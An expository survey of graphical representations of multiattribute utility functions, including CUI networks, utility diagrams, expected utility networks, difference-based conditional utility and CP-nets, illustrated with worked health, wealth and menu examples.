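Engel and Wellman's main example is a company choosing software for running auctions among its suppliers. The company grades each package on nine features. If each feature has five grades, there are 1,953,125 possible packages. Many features interact. For example, bidding on bundles of goods is more useful if the software can also calculate the total cost of dealing with each supplier, and less useful if an auction can have several stages, because buyers could then auction the goods separately. Six of the features all interact with one another, so a graph of additive independence needs a table with 5⁶ = 15,625 entries.

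Many of these interactions don't violate utility independence. For example, the cost calculation makes three kinds of bidding more useful in similar ways, so preferences among the three needn't depend on whether the software has the calculation. In the resulting network, no feature has more than three parents, so the largest table has 5⁴ = 625 entries. The network stores at most 4,330 numbers, counting f and g at all nine nodes.

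If a node's parents are not all linked to one another, we can break up its tables further by applying CUI again among the parents. This reduces the largest table in the software example to three features, or 125 entries. However, the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of times we repeat the step. In a small example with four attributes, Engel and Wellman replace two tables over three attributes with eight tables over two. If each attribute has five levels, this reduces the total from 250 entries to 200, but with yes-or-no attributes it would double the total from 16 to 32.

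With this refinement, the largest table in a CUI network never needs more attributes than the largest one in Bacchus and Grove's graph. GAI can still use smaller tables when the decomposition doesn't come from independences between pairs of attributes. The earlier example of the host who enjoys seeing each pair of three friends together is such a case. The host doesn't care whether Ann comes if the other two friends are absent, but wants her to come if one of them is there. No friend is utility independent of any other, so the CUI network needs a full table over all three, while GAI needs only a table for each pair. Engel and Wellman acknowledge that such cases exist but think people would find them hard to identify.

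GAI also makes expected utility easier to calculate, because we can average each of its terms separately. We generally can't do this in a CUI network, which multiplies functions from different nodes. Engel and Wellman accept this complexity because the software can handle it and the person answering the questions sees only simple conditions and small tables.

Finding the best outcome can still be easy. If no node has more than one child, we work from parents to children. In the location example, we first find the best level of wealth for each state of health, and this level is the same in the city and the country. We then find the best state of health for each location, and finally compare the two locations. At each step we only need to know which of several complete outcomes the person prefers, so we may not need numerical utilities.

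### Utility diagrams

Abbas (2010) defines arrows more directly in *General decompositions of multiattribute utility functions with partial utility independence*. If there is no arrow from attribute i to attribute j, then j is utility independent of i when all the other attributes are fixed. If there is no arrow in either direction, each is utility independent of the other. A double-headed arrow means that neither independence is assumed.

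The opening table has an arrow from health to wealth but none from wealth to health, because health can reverse preferences over wealth. The location example has all six possible arrows except the one from location to wealth. Its CUI network has no link between wealth and location, so someone who read it as a utility diagram would wrongly conclude that wealth doesn't affect where this person wants to live.

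If attribute j is utility independent of two attributes separately, it is also utility independent of them as a pair. But the diagram can't show that a group of attributes is utility independent of others, as a CUI network can. A diagram with no arrows means that every single attribute is utility independent of the rest, which gives the multilinear form. The multiplicative form has the same diagram, even though it also requires every group of attributes to be utility independent of the rest.

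To get formulas from the diagrams, Abbas assumes that each attribute has a worse and a better reference level whose order doesn't flip when the others change. This rules out the opening table. It also means that no yes-or-no attribute needs an arrow into it, because with two levels there is nothing else to change. An attribute with more levels needs one when the relative spacing of its levels changes, and with it the person's attitude to gambles. Here is an invented example:

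| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Excellent health** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| **Fair health** | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| **Poor health** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Abbas defines the conditional utility of x as its position between the worst level x⁰ and the best level x*, with the other attributes fixed:

u(x | rest) = [U(x, rest) − U(x⁰, rest)] / [U(x*, rest) − U(x⁰, rest)].

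Fair health has a conditional utility of 0.6 at every income, so health is utility independent of income. Middle income has a conditional utility of 0.5 in excellent health and 0.8 in poor health, perhaps because a middle income already pays for most of the care that money can buy. Someone in poor health would therefore prefer a guaranteed middle income to a gamble with a 70% chance of a high income and a 30% chance of a low one, while someone in excellent health would take the gamble. Both prefer more income to less, so the arrow from health to income could never be detected from choices between guaranteed outcomes.

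### Changing the order of expansion

Rearranging the definition of conditional utility gives

U(x, rest) = u(x | rest) × U(x*, rest) + [1 − u(x | rest)] × U(x⁰, rest).

In other words, any outcome is as good as a gamble between the best and worst levels of x, with the other attributes unchanged. We can then replace each of those two outcomes with a gamble on the next attribute, and continue until only combinations of best and worst levels remain. Abbas calls these combinations corners. In *The Multiattribute Utility Tree* (2011), he draws the sequence of gambles as a tree. To find the utility of an outcome, we start with the utilities of the corners and average back to the root.

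For fair health and a middle income, we could begin with health:

- The outcome is as good as a 0.6 chance of excellent health and a 0.4 chance of poor health, both with a middle income.
- In excellent health, a middle income is as good as an even chance of a high or low one, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
- In poor health, it is as good as a 0.8 chance of a high income, which is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

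The total is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.53, as in the table. Starting with income gives the same total but requires a different judgment, the conditional utility of middle income in fair health. From the table, this is (0.53 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.575.

The order changes which questions we ask but not the utilities. If we begin with health, we need to ask about income only at the two extremes of health, whereas if we begin with income, we need to ask about it at every level of health. We can check the answers by doing both. If the person says that a middle income in fair health is as good as a 0.7 chance of a high income, then either that answer is wrong, or one of the earlier answers is, or health isn't utility independent of income.

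The same approach works for any utility diagram without cycles. Leonelli and Smith (2017), in *Directed Expected Utility Networks*, point out that if we expand parents before their children, we only need the utilities of the corners and functions of one attribute at a time. Each function may depend on the attribute's parents, but by then the parents are at their best or worst levels. This removes most of the work caused by many levels, but not the work caused by many attributes, because the number of corners doubles with each attribute, however few arrows the diagram contains.

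People's answers may also contradict the independences in a diagram. This can't happen if the diagram is what Abbas calls canonical, meaning that no arrow connects two attributes that are each independent of at least one other attribute. In one of his canonical examples, the first of four attributes is independent of all the others, the second may depend only on the fourth, and the third and fourth may depend on anything. If each attribute has five levels, the diagram reduces the number of judgments required from 623 to 116. When a diagram isn't canonical, we have to check the answers for contradictions afterwards. Diagrams without cycles are often not canonical.

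### Probabilities and utilities in one graph

Leonelli and Smith's directed expected utility networks put a utility diagram and a Bayesian network on the same nodes. Solid arrows represent probabilistic dependence and dashed arrows represent utility dependence. Both kinds of arrow, just one or neither can connect two nodes. La Mura and Shoham had already represented both kinds of dependence in one graph, but with undirected links and a different notion of conditional utility.

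The dashed arrows must not form a cycle, and a dashed arrow cannot go from i to j if a path of solid arrows leads from j back to i. If there is such a path, we can reverse solid arrows with Bayes' rule, though this usually means adding more of them. Reversing the dashed arrow would change the independence assumption to one that may be false.

To see how the algorithm works, suppose an action in the health and income example gives an even chance of excellent or fair health. Someone in excellent health is then equally likely to have a high or middle income, and someone in fair health is equally likely to have a middle or low income. The graph has a solid arrow and a dashed arrow from health to income.

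The algorithm starts with the last node, income, and averages each of its conditional utility functions over the probabilities of income given health:

| Actual health | Average using the function for excellent health | Average using the function for poor health |
|---|---|---|
| **Excellent** | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| **Fair** | 0.25 | 0.4 |

It then moves back to health, whose conditional utility is 1 for excellent and 0.6 for fair. It multiplies this by the averages for excellent health, and one minus it by the averages for poor health, and then averages over the probabilities of health. The result is a weight for each corner:

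| Corner | Weight | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent health, high income | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Excellent health, low income | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Poor health, high income | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Poor health, low income | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility is 0.645. The weights add up to 1 and describe a gamble over the four corners that is exactly as good as the action. The action never leads to poor health, so the weights are not the probabilities of its outcomes.

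A faster version works on a join tree. Its steps match those of the standard algorithm for influence diagrams, except that it multiplies where that algorithm adds. To use it, we may have to add solid arrows between attributes that are probabilistically independent, which makes the graph less informative.

### Free school meals

Leonelli and Smith developed the method for a project that helps British local authorities compare policies on food poverty. An earlier model had used an additive utility function, but discussions with the people involved showed that this was far from ideal. The new network has four attributes: changes in health, educational attainment, social cohesion and cost. Solid arrows run from health to education and social cohesion. Dashed arrows run from health to education, and from health and education to cost.

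*Directed expected utility networks* (Leonelli and Smith, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives numbers that show how much a dashed arrow can matter. Lower cost is always better, but the conditional utility of leaving the budget unchanged is about 0.88 when health and education are both at their best and less than 0.01 when both are at their worst. In the worst case, the authority would therefore give up an unchanged budget for a 1% chance of the largest possible saving and a 99% chance of the largest possible increase.

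The network's expected utilities are 0.29 for making more pupils eligible for free school meals, 0.21 for no change, and 0.19 for making fewer eligible. These figures demonstrate the calculation but are weak evidence about school meals. Leonelli and Smith describe their parameter values as plausible, but under the first policy these values imply about a one in five chance that social cohesion will rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible on an index that runs from 0 to 100. They also don't report which policy an additive utility function would have favoured, so we can't tell whether the dashed arrows affected the recommendation.

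The example has the consistency problem too, because its utility diagram isn't canonical. There is no arrow from social cohesion to education, so the conditional utility of unchanged exam results should be the same at every level of social cohesion. But when health is halfway up its utility scale and cost is at its worst, this conditional utility is about 0.32 with the worst social cohesion and 0.31 with the best. The difference is small, but it means the utility function doesn't quite have the independences that the graph shows.

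## Can conditional utility obey the rules of conditional probability?

Bayesian networks work because conditional probabilities combine by simple rules. The product rule, P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y), lets us build a large distribution from small tables. Bayes' rule, P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y), lets us reverse an arrow. Utility independence has no such rule for its arrows, so reversing one changes the assumption it represents. Shoham's conditional utility does obey both rules, but it applies to sets of utility factors, not to attributes. Two later proposals define a conditional utility for attributes that obeys similar rules, one by dividing utilities and the other by subtracting them.

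### Ratios of utilities

La Mura and Shoham choose a reference value for each attribute, such as "not healthy" and "not wealthy", and require every utility to be positive. If X is a set of attributes with reference value x⁰, and Y is all the others, they define

w(x | y) = u(x, y) / u(x⁰, y).

This ratio is how many times as good x is as its reference value when everything else stays fixed. If the ratio doesn't depend on some of the other attributes, X is independent of those attributes given the rest. The same definition applied to the probability ratio, q(x | y) = p(x, y)/p(x⁰, y), gives ordinary conditional independence.

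They compare two tables for health and wealth:

| | Both | Health only | Wealth only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First table** | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Second table** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the first table, health triples utility both with wealth (from 2 to 6) and without it (from 1 to 3), so health and wealth are independent in the ratio sense. In the second, health doubles utility for a wealthy person but triples it for anyone else, so they are dependent in that sense. Additive independence gives the opposite answers, because health adds 4 with wealth and 2 without it in the first table, but adds 2 in both cases in the second.

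Two goods that both matter cannot be independent in both the ratio sense and the additive sense. If health triples utility at every level of wealth, it adds more utility for a wealthier person. Goods that are independent in the ratio sense are therefore always complements.

### Networks with two kinds of link

An expected utility network is an undirected graph with one kind of link for probabilities and another for utilities. Each node stores its ratios q and w for every combination of its neighbours' values. If two attributes have no utility link between them, neither one's utility ratio depends on the other when all the remaining attributes are fixed. La Mura and Shoham prove that there is always a graph that matches these independences exactly, by checking that the independences satisfy the same five conditions that Bacchus and Grove used.

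We recover a utility by starting at the reference outcome, changing one attribute at a time, and multiplying the ratios. In the first table, health contributes a factor of 3 and wealth a factor of 2, so having both is 6 times as good as having neither. In the second, health contributes a factor of 3, but wealth then contributes only 4/3 because the person is already healthy, so having both is 4 times as good as having neither. Each ratio compares two complete outcomes, so people can state their preferences without knowing any probabilities.

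Probabilities come in when we ask for the utility of an event, such as being healthy. La Mura and Shoham define it as the average utility of the outcomes in the event, weighted by their probabilities given the event. They then scale all utilities so that the average over every outcome is 1. An event with a utility above 1 is good, and one with a utility below 1 is bad. The conditional utility of an event E given F is

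u(E | F) = u(E and F) / u(F),

which makes the product rule exact.

If all four outcomes in the first table are equally likely, their average utility is 3, and dividing each utility by this average gives 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Being healthy has a utility of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and being wealthy has a utility of (2 + 2/3)/2 = 4/3. Multiplying these gives 2, the utility of being both, just as the probabilities of independent events multiply.

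This also requires health and wealth to be probabilistically independent. If the probability is 0.4 for having both, 0.4 for having neither, and 0.1 for having each one alone, being healthy has a utility of about 1.64 and being wealthy about 1.58. Their product is 2.58, but having both is worth only 1.82. Being healthy is now good partly because healthy people are likely to be wealthy, and multiplying counts this twice.

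Bayes' rule for utilities, u(F | E) = u(E | F) × u(F)/u(E), has the same form as the rule for probabilities, but calculating u(E) from the cases where F is true and false also requires the probability of F given E. La Mura and Shoham call this relationship "hybrid". They also show that multiplying each event's utility by its probability gives a second probability distribution, which represents value. Utility is then value divided by belief, both of which are probability measures. In the example with equally likely outcomes, the value distribution is 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12.

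### Making decisions separately

La Mura and Shoham put both kinds of link in one graph to find decisions that don't depend on each other. They prove that if a set of variables A separates B from C through both kinds of link, then the expected utilities of B and C multiply once A is known. Someone who controls variables in both B and C could then hand the two decisions to separate agents, and neither agent would need information about the other's decision.

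For example, a patient with the utilities in the first table is deciding whether to have a treatment and whether to make an investment. The treatment raises the chance of being healthy from 0.5 to 0.7 and doesn't affect wealth. The investment raises the chance of being wealthy from 0.5 to 0.8 and doesn't affect health. The treatment raises the average health ratio from 2 to 2.4, and the investment raises the average wealth ratio from 1.5 to 1.8. Each therefore multiplies expected utility by 1.2, regardless of the other decision. If the treatment were expensive, a probability link would connect it to wealth, and the patient would have to consider the decisions together.

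The theorem gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for separate decisions. In the second table, health and wealth have a utility link, but the treatment adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to expected utility whatever the patient does about the investment. So a utility link doesn't show that the decisions affect each other.

The two kinds of link also make room for things that are valuable only as means, which had no natural place in Shoham's 1997 networks. For example, a patient may not care about a vaccination in itself. Its utility ratio is then 1 in every case, so it has no utility links. But if it raises the chance of being healthy from 0.5 to 0.7, it has a probability link to health. With the utilities in the first table, its expected utility relative to no vaccination is 2.4/2 = 1.2. If the vaccine turned out not to work, the probability link would disappear and this expected-utility ratio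 would fall to 1.

La Mura and Shoham's longer example is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The variables are your value for the item, your bid, your rival's value, your rival's bid, and the result (who wins and at what price). The only utility link is between the result and your value. The bids affect your utility only through the result. La Mura and Shoham assume that winning an item of value v at price m multiplies your utility by (1 + v)/(1 + m), and that losing leaves it unchanged.

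If the item is worth 9 to you, winning at a price of 4 doubles your utility and winning at a price of 19 halves it. Winning is worthwhile only at prices below 9. The price is your rival's bid, so a bid of 9 wins at all of those prices and at none above 9. Your best bid is therefore exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever you expect your rival to do. La Mura and Shoham derive this well-known result directly from the formula for expected utility, so the example illustrates the links but doesn't use the theorem on separation.

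### What happens when we add a constant?

The first table is Bacchus and Grove's original table with 1 added to every entry, and the second is the additive table with 1 added. Adding a constant never changes a preference, so we could equally well have added something else to the original table:

| Constant added | Both | Health only | Wealth only | Neither | Health ratio if wealthy | Health ratio if not |
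|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 |
| **10** | 15 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 1.36 | 1.2 |

All three rows represent the same person, who would make the same choice between any two lotteries. The network has no utility link between health and wealth in the first row, but it has one in the other two.

In fact, for any two yes-or-no goods that are complements, exactly one constant removes the link. It is

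[u(health) × u(wealth) − u(both) × u(neither)] / [u(both) + u(neither) − u(health) − u(wealth)],

which for the original table is (2 × 1 − 5 × 0)/(5 + 0 − 2 − 1) = 1. The classical multiplicative form already contained this constant. Its formula for the original table was 1 + 5U = (1 + 2h)(1 + w), and the left-hand side takes the values 6, 3, 2 and 1.

For substitutes, no constant works. Suppose having both health and wealth is worth 1, health alone 0.8, wealth alone 0.6 and neither 0. The formula then gives a constant of −1.2, and adding it makes all four utilities negative, which La Mura and Shoham don't allow.

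La Mura and Shoham respond to the problem by normalizing the scale. Just as probabilities run from 0 to 1, utilities should average 1. But this condition doesn't fix the scale's zero point. If the four outcomes are equally likely, dividing the first row by 3 gives 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and dividing the second by 4 gives 1.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Both rows now average 1, but only the second has a link. La Mura and Shoham recognize in a footnote that they must also fix the utility of a second event, which they do by expressing utilities as multiples of the reference outcome's utility.

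That makes the numbers unique, but it relies on information that isn't in the person's preferences. We can't tell from their choices between lotteries whether having both is 6 or 3.5 times as good as having neither. La Mura and Shoham think such ratios are natural to ask for, because they involve only rough comparisons of size. People may well be willing to answer, but the link then depends on an answer that we can't check against any gamble over the four outcomes.

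The ratios would have a clearer meaning if the zero were a particular outcome. On the scale in the first row, the zero is an outcome so bad that having neither health nor wealth is as good as a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of wealth alone. If this outcome were death, for example, we could ask the person whether they were indifferent between the two. The absence of a link would then be a testable claim, but one about how they compare health, wealth and death. Since every utility in the network must be positive, the zero outcome that gives the ratios their meaning would have to stay outside the model.

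Attribute dominance utility, in which the worst level of any attribute makes the outcome as bad as possible, has a natural zero of this kind. In *The Algebra of Utility Inference*, Abbas derives rules for this case by adapting physicist Richard Cox's argument for the rules of probability. The main assumption is that the utility of x and y together depends only on the utility of x and the utility of y once x is guaranteed. With three attributes, it shouldn't matter which two we combine first. These conditions and a second assumption, about complements, give the earlier rule for writing such a utility as a marginal utility times a conditional utility. Bayes' rule follows because we could also have started with y.

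Abbas also gives a rule for cases where either attribute is enough: U(x or y) = U(x) + U(y) − U(x, y). For example, a company might not mind which of two years its profit comes in, apart from discounting. If its utility for each year's profit is exponential (such as 1 − e^(−γx) for profit x in the first year), the rule gives an exponential utility for the discounted total. Ratios can thus help describe substitutes, but the zero must still come from attributes whose worst level is intolerable.

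Leonelli and Smith also object that expected utility networks use a non-standard conditional utility and that nobody had developed fast routines for calculating with them. La Mura and Shoham had left efficiency for later work. Leonelli and Smith take their own definition of conditional utility from Abbas. It is a ratio of differences, so adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change it, but it doesn't obey the product rule.

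### Differences of utilities

Brafman and Engel (2010), in *Decomposed Utility Functions and Graphical Models for Reasoning about Preferences*, develop a definition that they had introduced the year before. It also begins with reference values, but uses them to give a utility to a partial description of an outcome. The utility of x alone, u(x), is the utility of the outcome that has x and the reference value of every other attribute. The outcome with only reference values has a utility of 0. Conditional utility is then

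u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y),

or what x adds when y is already there. If y is an amount of money and x is a small increase in it, this is close to what economists call marginal utility.

In the original table, with "neither" as the reference outcome, u(health) is 2, u(wealth) is 1 and u(health, wealth) is 5. Health given wealth is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4, and wealth given health is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Adding a constant to every entry in the table before setting "neither" to zero changes none of these numbers.

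The chain rule for several attributes follows from the definition:

u(x, y, z) = u(x) + u(y | x) + u(z | x, y).

Written out, the right-hand side is u(x) + [u(x, y) − u(x)] + [u(x, y, z) − u(x, y)], where everything cancels except u(x, y, z). Bayes' rule comes from writing u(x, y) in two ways, as u(y) + u(x | y) and as u(x) + u(y | x). Setting these equal gives

u(x | y) = u(y | x) + u(x) − u(y).

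For health and wealth, this is 4 = 3 + 2 − 1. Both are the usual rules of probability with addition in place of multiplication and subtraction in place of division, as we would get by taking the logarithms of probabilities.

Logarithms also connect the two definitions, because the log of a ratio of utilities is a difference of logs. La Mura and Shoham's independence is therefore the difference version applied to log u. In their first table, log 6 = log 3 + log 2, so the logarithms are additive. But taking logarithms isn't an allowed change of scale, because it changes preferences between gambles even though it keeps the ranking of guaranteed outcomes. A missing link therefore means something different about the person under each definition.

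### Independence that behaves like probability

In the difference version, X is independent of Y given Z if u(x | y, z) = u(x | z) for all values. When X, Y and Z include every attribute, this is the same as conditional additive independence. The definition is new only when some attributes are left out. Probability deals with omitted variables by averaging over them, which Bacchus and Grove couldn't do with utilities. The difference version sets the omitted attributes to their reference values instead.

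With this change, Brafman and Engel show that utility independence has the same properties as probabilistic independence. In particular, it is a semi-graphoid, which is Pearl and Paz's name for any independence relation that obeys four axioms. Two of them are symmetry and decomposition, which were also among the five conditions for an exact undirected graph. The other two, again with Z fixed throughout, are:

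| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weak union | If X is independent of Y and W together, it is still independent of Y once W is fixed. |
| Contraction | If X is independent of Y, and of W once Y is fixed, it is independent of Y and W together. |

Symmetry holds because independence of X and Y means that u(x, y, z) + u(z) = u(x, z) + u(y, z), and swapping x and y leaves this equation unchanged. Decomposition follows from setting the attributes we want to drop to their reference values. Contraction holds because its two assumptions give u(x | y, w, z) = u(x | y, z) = u(x | z). Weak union holds because u(x | y, w, z) and u(x | w, z) both equal u(x | z), the second by decomposition. Vassend proves the same result but doesn't say how to treat attributes that we leave out, and so has to assume decomposition.

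Bacchus and Grove's independence obeys strong union, but the four axioms do not include it. Under these axioms, fixing one attribute can make two independent attributes dependent, as learning whether the alarm sounded does for burglary and earthquake.

### The directed network

These axioms are enough to build a network in the same way as a Bayesian network. We put the attributes in some order and apply the chain rule, which gives each attribute a term conditional on all the earlier ones. We then drop any earlier attributes that make no difference once the rest are fixed. Those that remain are the parents, and

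u(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ u(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

The diner who wanted the wine and dessert to suit the main course is a convenient example. In the original version, fish with red wine and ice cream had a utility of 0, so we can use that menu as the reference:

| Node | Parent | Conditional utility |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | steak 7 |
| Wine | main course | white: −4 with steak, 4 with fish |
| Dessert | main course | cake: −1 with steak, 1 with fish |

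Reference values have a conditional utility of 0, so the table leaves them out. Steak with white wine and cake is worth 7 − 4 − 1 = 2, which matches the earlier utilities. The network needs five numbers, while a full list of menus would need seven.

An arrow from main course to wine means that what the wine adds may depend on the main course. This dependence is symmetric, so we could also reverse the arrow and use Bayes' rule to get the new table entries. For example, the utility of steak given white wine is −4 + 7 − 4 = −1. With the arrow reversed, steak with white wine and cake is worth 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, as before. In a utility diagram, by contrast, an arrow from main course to wine and one from wine to main course are different claims about the diner.

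The likeness to probability also lets us reuse algorithms. In belief propagation, a standard method for Bayesian networks, each node sends its neighbours a summary of the part of the network behind it. Brafman and Engel show that this can work for utilities, with the same formal guarantees. One version finds the most probable combination of values by multiplying probabilities and keeping the largest products. If we add utilities instead, the same steps find the best outcome.

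This is essentially how Gonzales and Perny search a GAI tree. Brafman and Engel's result explains the similarity, and they expect other algorithms for probabilities to carry over to utilities.

### Is subtraction the only possibility?

Vassend's theorem, mentioned earlier as a problem for Shoham's ratios, gives a general reason to prefer differences. Let J be u(x, y) and M be u(y), and write conditional utility as f(J, M), a function that increases with J and is differentiable at (0, 0). The condition on the zero and unit is then

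f(aJ + b, aM + b) = a × f(J, M) for every positive a and every b,

and only k(J − M) with k positive satisfies it. We can set k to 1 by choosing the unit.

Subtracting M from both utilities changes only the zero, so f(J, M) must equal f(J − M, 0), which depends only on the difference. Changing the unit then shows that multiplying the difference by any positive number multiplies f by the same number. So f is a straight line on each side of zero, though the two lines could have different slopes. Differentiability rules out a kink where they meet.

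That last step is needed because a definition that counted losses double would satisfy every other condition. White wine with steak would then have a conditional utility of −8 instead of −4, and the choice of zero would still not matter. But the chain rule would fail, because 7 − 8 is −1, and the utility of steak with white wine and ice cream is 3. The chain rule, u(x, y) = u(y) + u(x | y), by itself requires conditional utility to be the difference, so anyone who accepts it doesn't need to assume smoothness.

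The assumption that only J and M matter also excludes some sensible definitions. Leonelli and Smith's ratio of differences doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit, but it uses the utilities of the best and worst levels, so it isn't a function of J and M alone. The theorem therefore rules out La Mura and Shoham's simple ratio but not every ratio.

Another definition with an extra term is in Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, where utilities (called desirabilities) belong to propositions such as "it will rain tomorrow". The desirability of h given f is

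V(h | f) = V(f and h) − V(f) + V(⊤),

where ⊤ is a proposition that is certain to be true. Bradley sets V(⊤) to 0, which leaves the difference. If we keep the extra term and add a constant to every desirability, conditional desirability rises by the same constant, so it stays on the same scale as the rest. This breaks Vassend's condition on the zero and unit, but it never changes which propositions are independent. Vassend also cites a later argument by Bradley that anyone who uses another definition can be turned into a money pump, meaning that they would accept a series of trades that is certain to lose them money.

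### The cost of reference values

Subtraction removes the dependence on the zero, but independence can now depend on the reference values instead. Suppose that a holiday is worth 1 to someone who has a passport (x), a plane ticket (y) and a week off work (z), and that nothing else matters. With each attribute equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, u = xyz. Let the reference values for the passport and ticket be 0:

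| Reference value for the week off | u(passport) | u(ticket) | u(passport, ticket) | u(passport given ticket) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (no week off)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 (week off)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the reference is no week off, the passport and ticket are independent, because neither is useful even with the other. If the reference is a week off, they are dependent, because the ticket makes the passport useful. The person's preferences are the same in both rows.

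The two reference values give different networks. With the first, arrows run from the passport and the ticket to the week off, with none between the passport and ticket. This is the same pattern as burglary, earthquake and alarm, and fixing the week off at 1 makes the passport and ticket interact. With the second, the passport and ticket also need an arrow between them. Bacchus and Grove's graph is a triangle in both cases. The missing arrow saves nothing here, since the table for the week off has to cover all three attributes anyway.

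Some missing arrows don't depend on the reference values. Once the main course is fixed, the diner's wine and dessert are independent for any reference values, because this independence leaves no attribute out. The same is true of any independence that holds for every fixed value of the omitted attributes. But if we accepted only these, we would have just conditional additive independence and lose the additional independences that make the difference version resemble probability. La Mura and Shoham's ratio independence doesn't depend on the reference values either, because it always holds every other attribute fixed, but it does depend on the zero of the utility scale.

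An alternative is to average over the omitted attributes according to the person's beliefs, as La Mura and Shoham do for events and Bradley does for propositions. This avoids an arbitrary reference value but makes independence depend on the person's beliefs. Suppose the person thinks their chances of getting a passport and a ticket are even and independent. If they are certain that they won't get the week off, the passport and ticket are independent in utility. If they think there is a 10% chance of getting the week off, the ticket raises what the passport adds, relative to their current prospects, from 0.025 to 0.05. A change in the person's beliefs about the week off can therefore add a link to the graph without any change in what they want.

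## What do the arrows in a CP-net say?

In several of the networks so far, the links depend on where we put the zero or which reference values we choose. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, avoid this because they don't use numbers. An arrow from main course to wine in a CP-net means that the person's ranking of the wines may change with the main course.

In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) designed these networks for people who have neither the patience nor the ability to state utilities. Such people can still make statements like one the paper quotes from Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, price and so on, not that every round table is better than every square one. This is a ceteris paribus preference, one that holds when everything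 else is equal.

In a CP-net, each attribute has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. The missing arrows mean that nothing else affects this ranking. If X is an attribute, u a combination of its parents' values and Y all the remaining attributes, then for any values x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂,

(x₁, u, y₁) is at least as good as (x₂, u, y₁) exactly when (x₁, u, y₂) is at least as good as (x₂, u, y₂).

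Consider a diner with these preferences:

| Node | Parent | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |

An improving change gives one attribute a better value, according to its table, and leaves everything else alone. Starting from meat with white wine, the diner can make three in a row:

- Change white wine to red, because red is better with meat.
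- Change meat to fish, because fish is better whatever the wine.
- Change red wine to white, because white is better with fish.

The full order, from best to worst, is therefore fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, meat with white. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in a network without cycles, one outcome is certain to be better than another exactly when a series of improving changes leads from the second to the first. They also prove that at least one complete ranking always fits such a network.

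### Why parents matter more than children

The diner prefers fish with red wine, which has the wrong wine, to meat with red wine, which has the wrong main course. The wrong main course must therefore disappoint the diner more than the wrong wine, although nobody asked the diner to compare the two.

Because no arrow runs from wine to main course, fish must rank above meat with any wine, even a red that suits only the meat. If the main course also determined the best side dish, fish would still have to rank above meat when the wine and the side dish both suited only the meat. A parent can therefore outweigh several of its children at once.

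The preference on a parent doesn't necessarily outweigh those on a child and a grandchild together. Suppose the diner also chooses a cheese, and prefers goat's cheese with white wine and blue cheese with red. Fish with red wine and goat's cheese has the wrong wine and the wrong cheese, while meat with red wine and blue cheese has only the wrong main course. No series of improving changes connects these two menus, so the diner could prefer either. This is the only such pair among the 28 possible pairs.

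The importance of parents also causes a problem when someone doesn't mind whether they eat fish or meat but wants the wine to match. For this person, fish with white is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. Meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white. Fish with white would then be better than itself, so an arrow from main course to wine is wrong here, even though the best wine depends on the main course.

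### Rankings without strengths

The original health and wealth table needs no arrow in a CP-net, because a CP-net records only rankings, and having each good is better whether or not the person has the other. But Bacchus and Grove's graph needs a link, because wealth makes health more valuable.

For a person who finds wealth a burden when healthy but not when ill, the CP-net needs an arrow from health to wealth. Abbas's utility diagrams have the same arrow. They also have one from health to income for a person whose attitude to income gambles changes with their health, but the CP-net doesn't, because that person always prefers more income to less. Whenever a CP-net needs an arrow, an additive graph needs a link, since a change from better to worse is also a change in the size of the gain. But an additive graph can also need a link where the CP-net needs no arrow.

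A CP-net ignores how strong preferences are, which makes it easy to specify but leaves many outcomes unranked. The CP-net for health and wealth puts having both at the top and neither at the bottom, but doesn't rank health alone against wealth alone. With 20 yes-or-no attributes and no arrows, 20 statements specify the whole network but rank only about 0.6% of the pairs of outcomes. In every other pair, each outcome is better on at least one attribute. The statements also aren't enough to choose between gambles, such as the two lotteries that Bacchus and Grove used to test for additive independence.

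### Finding the best outcome

To find the best outcome, we start with the attributes that have no parents and work down the arrows, setting each attribute to its best value given the choices already made. The diner picks fish, then white wine, then goat's cheese. If the kitchen has run out of fish, we fix the main course as meat and continue as before, which gives red wine and blue cheese. This takes one step per attribute, and unlike in a GAI network, we never have to go back.

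Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. In their example, a physician prefers to hide a CT scan at first. With the scan hidden, the X-ray appears with its segments marked, next to a graph of muscle activity. If a reader opens part of the CT scan, the system keeps that choice fixed and goes through the network again. The X-ray now appears without the segments, and a summary of the physician's notes appears with it.

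The method works when the restrictions fix particular attributes. If a restaurant rules out some combinations instead, the program may have to compare the remaining menus, which can be much harder.

### Why comparing two outcomes can be hard

To show that one outcome is better than another, we need a series of improving changes between them, and the right series may not be obvious. Take meat with white wine and goat's cheese, and fish with white wine and blue cheese. The wine is the same in both, so we might expect to leave it alone and just change meat to fish. But that produces the best menu of all, with no improving changes left. The series that works is:

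- white wine to red
- goat's cheese to blue
- meat to fish
- red wine back to white

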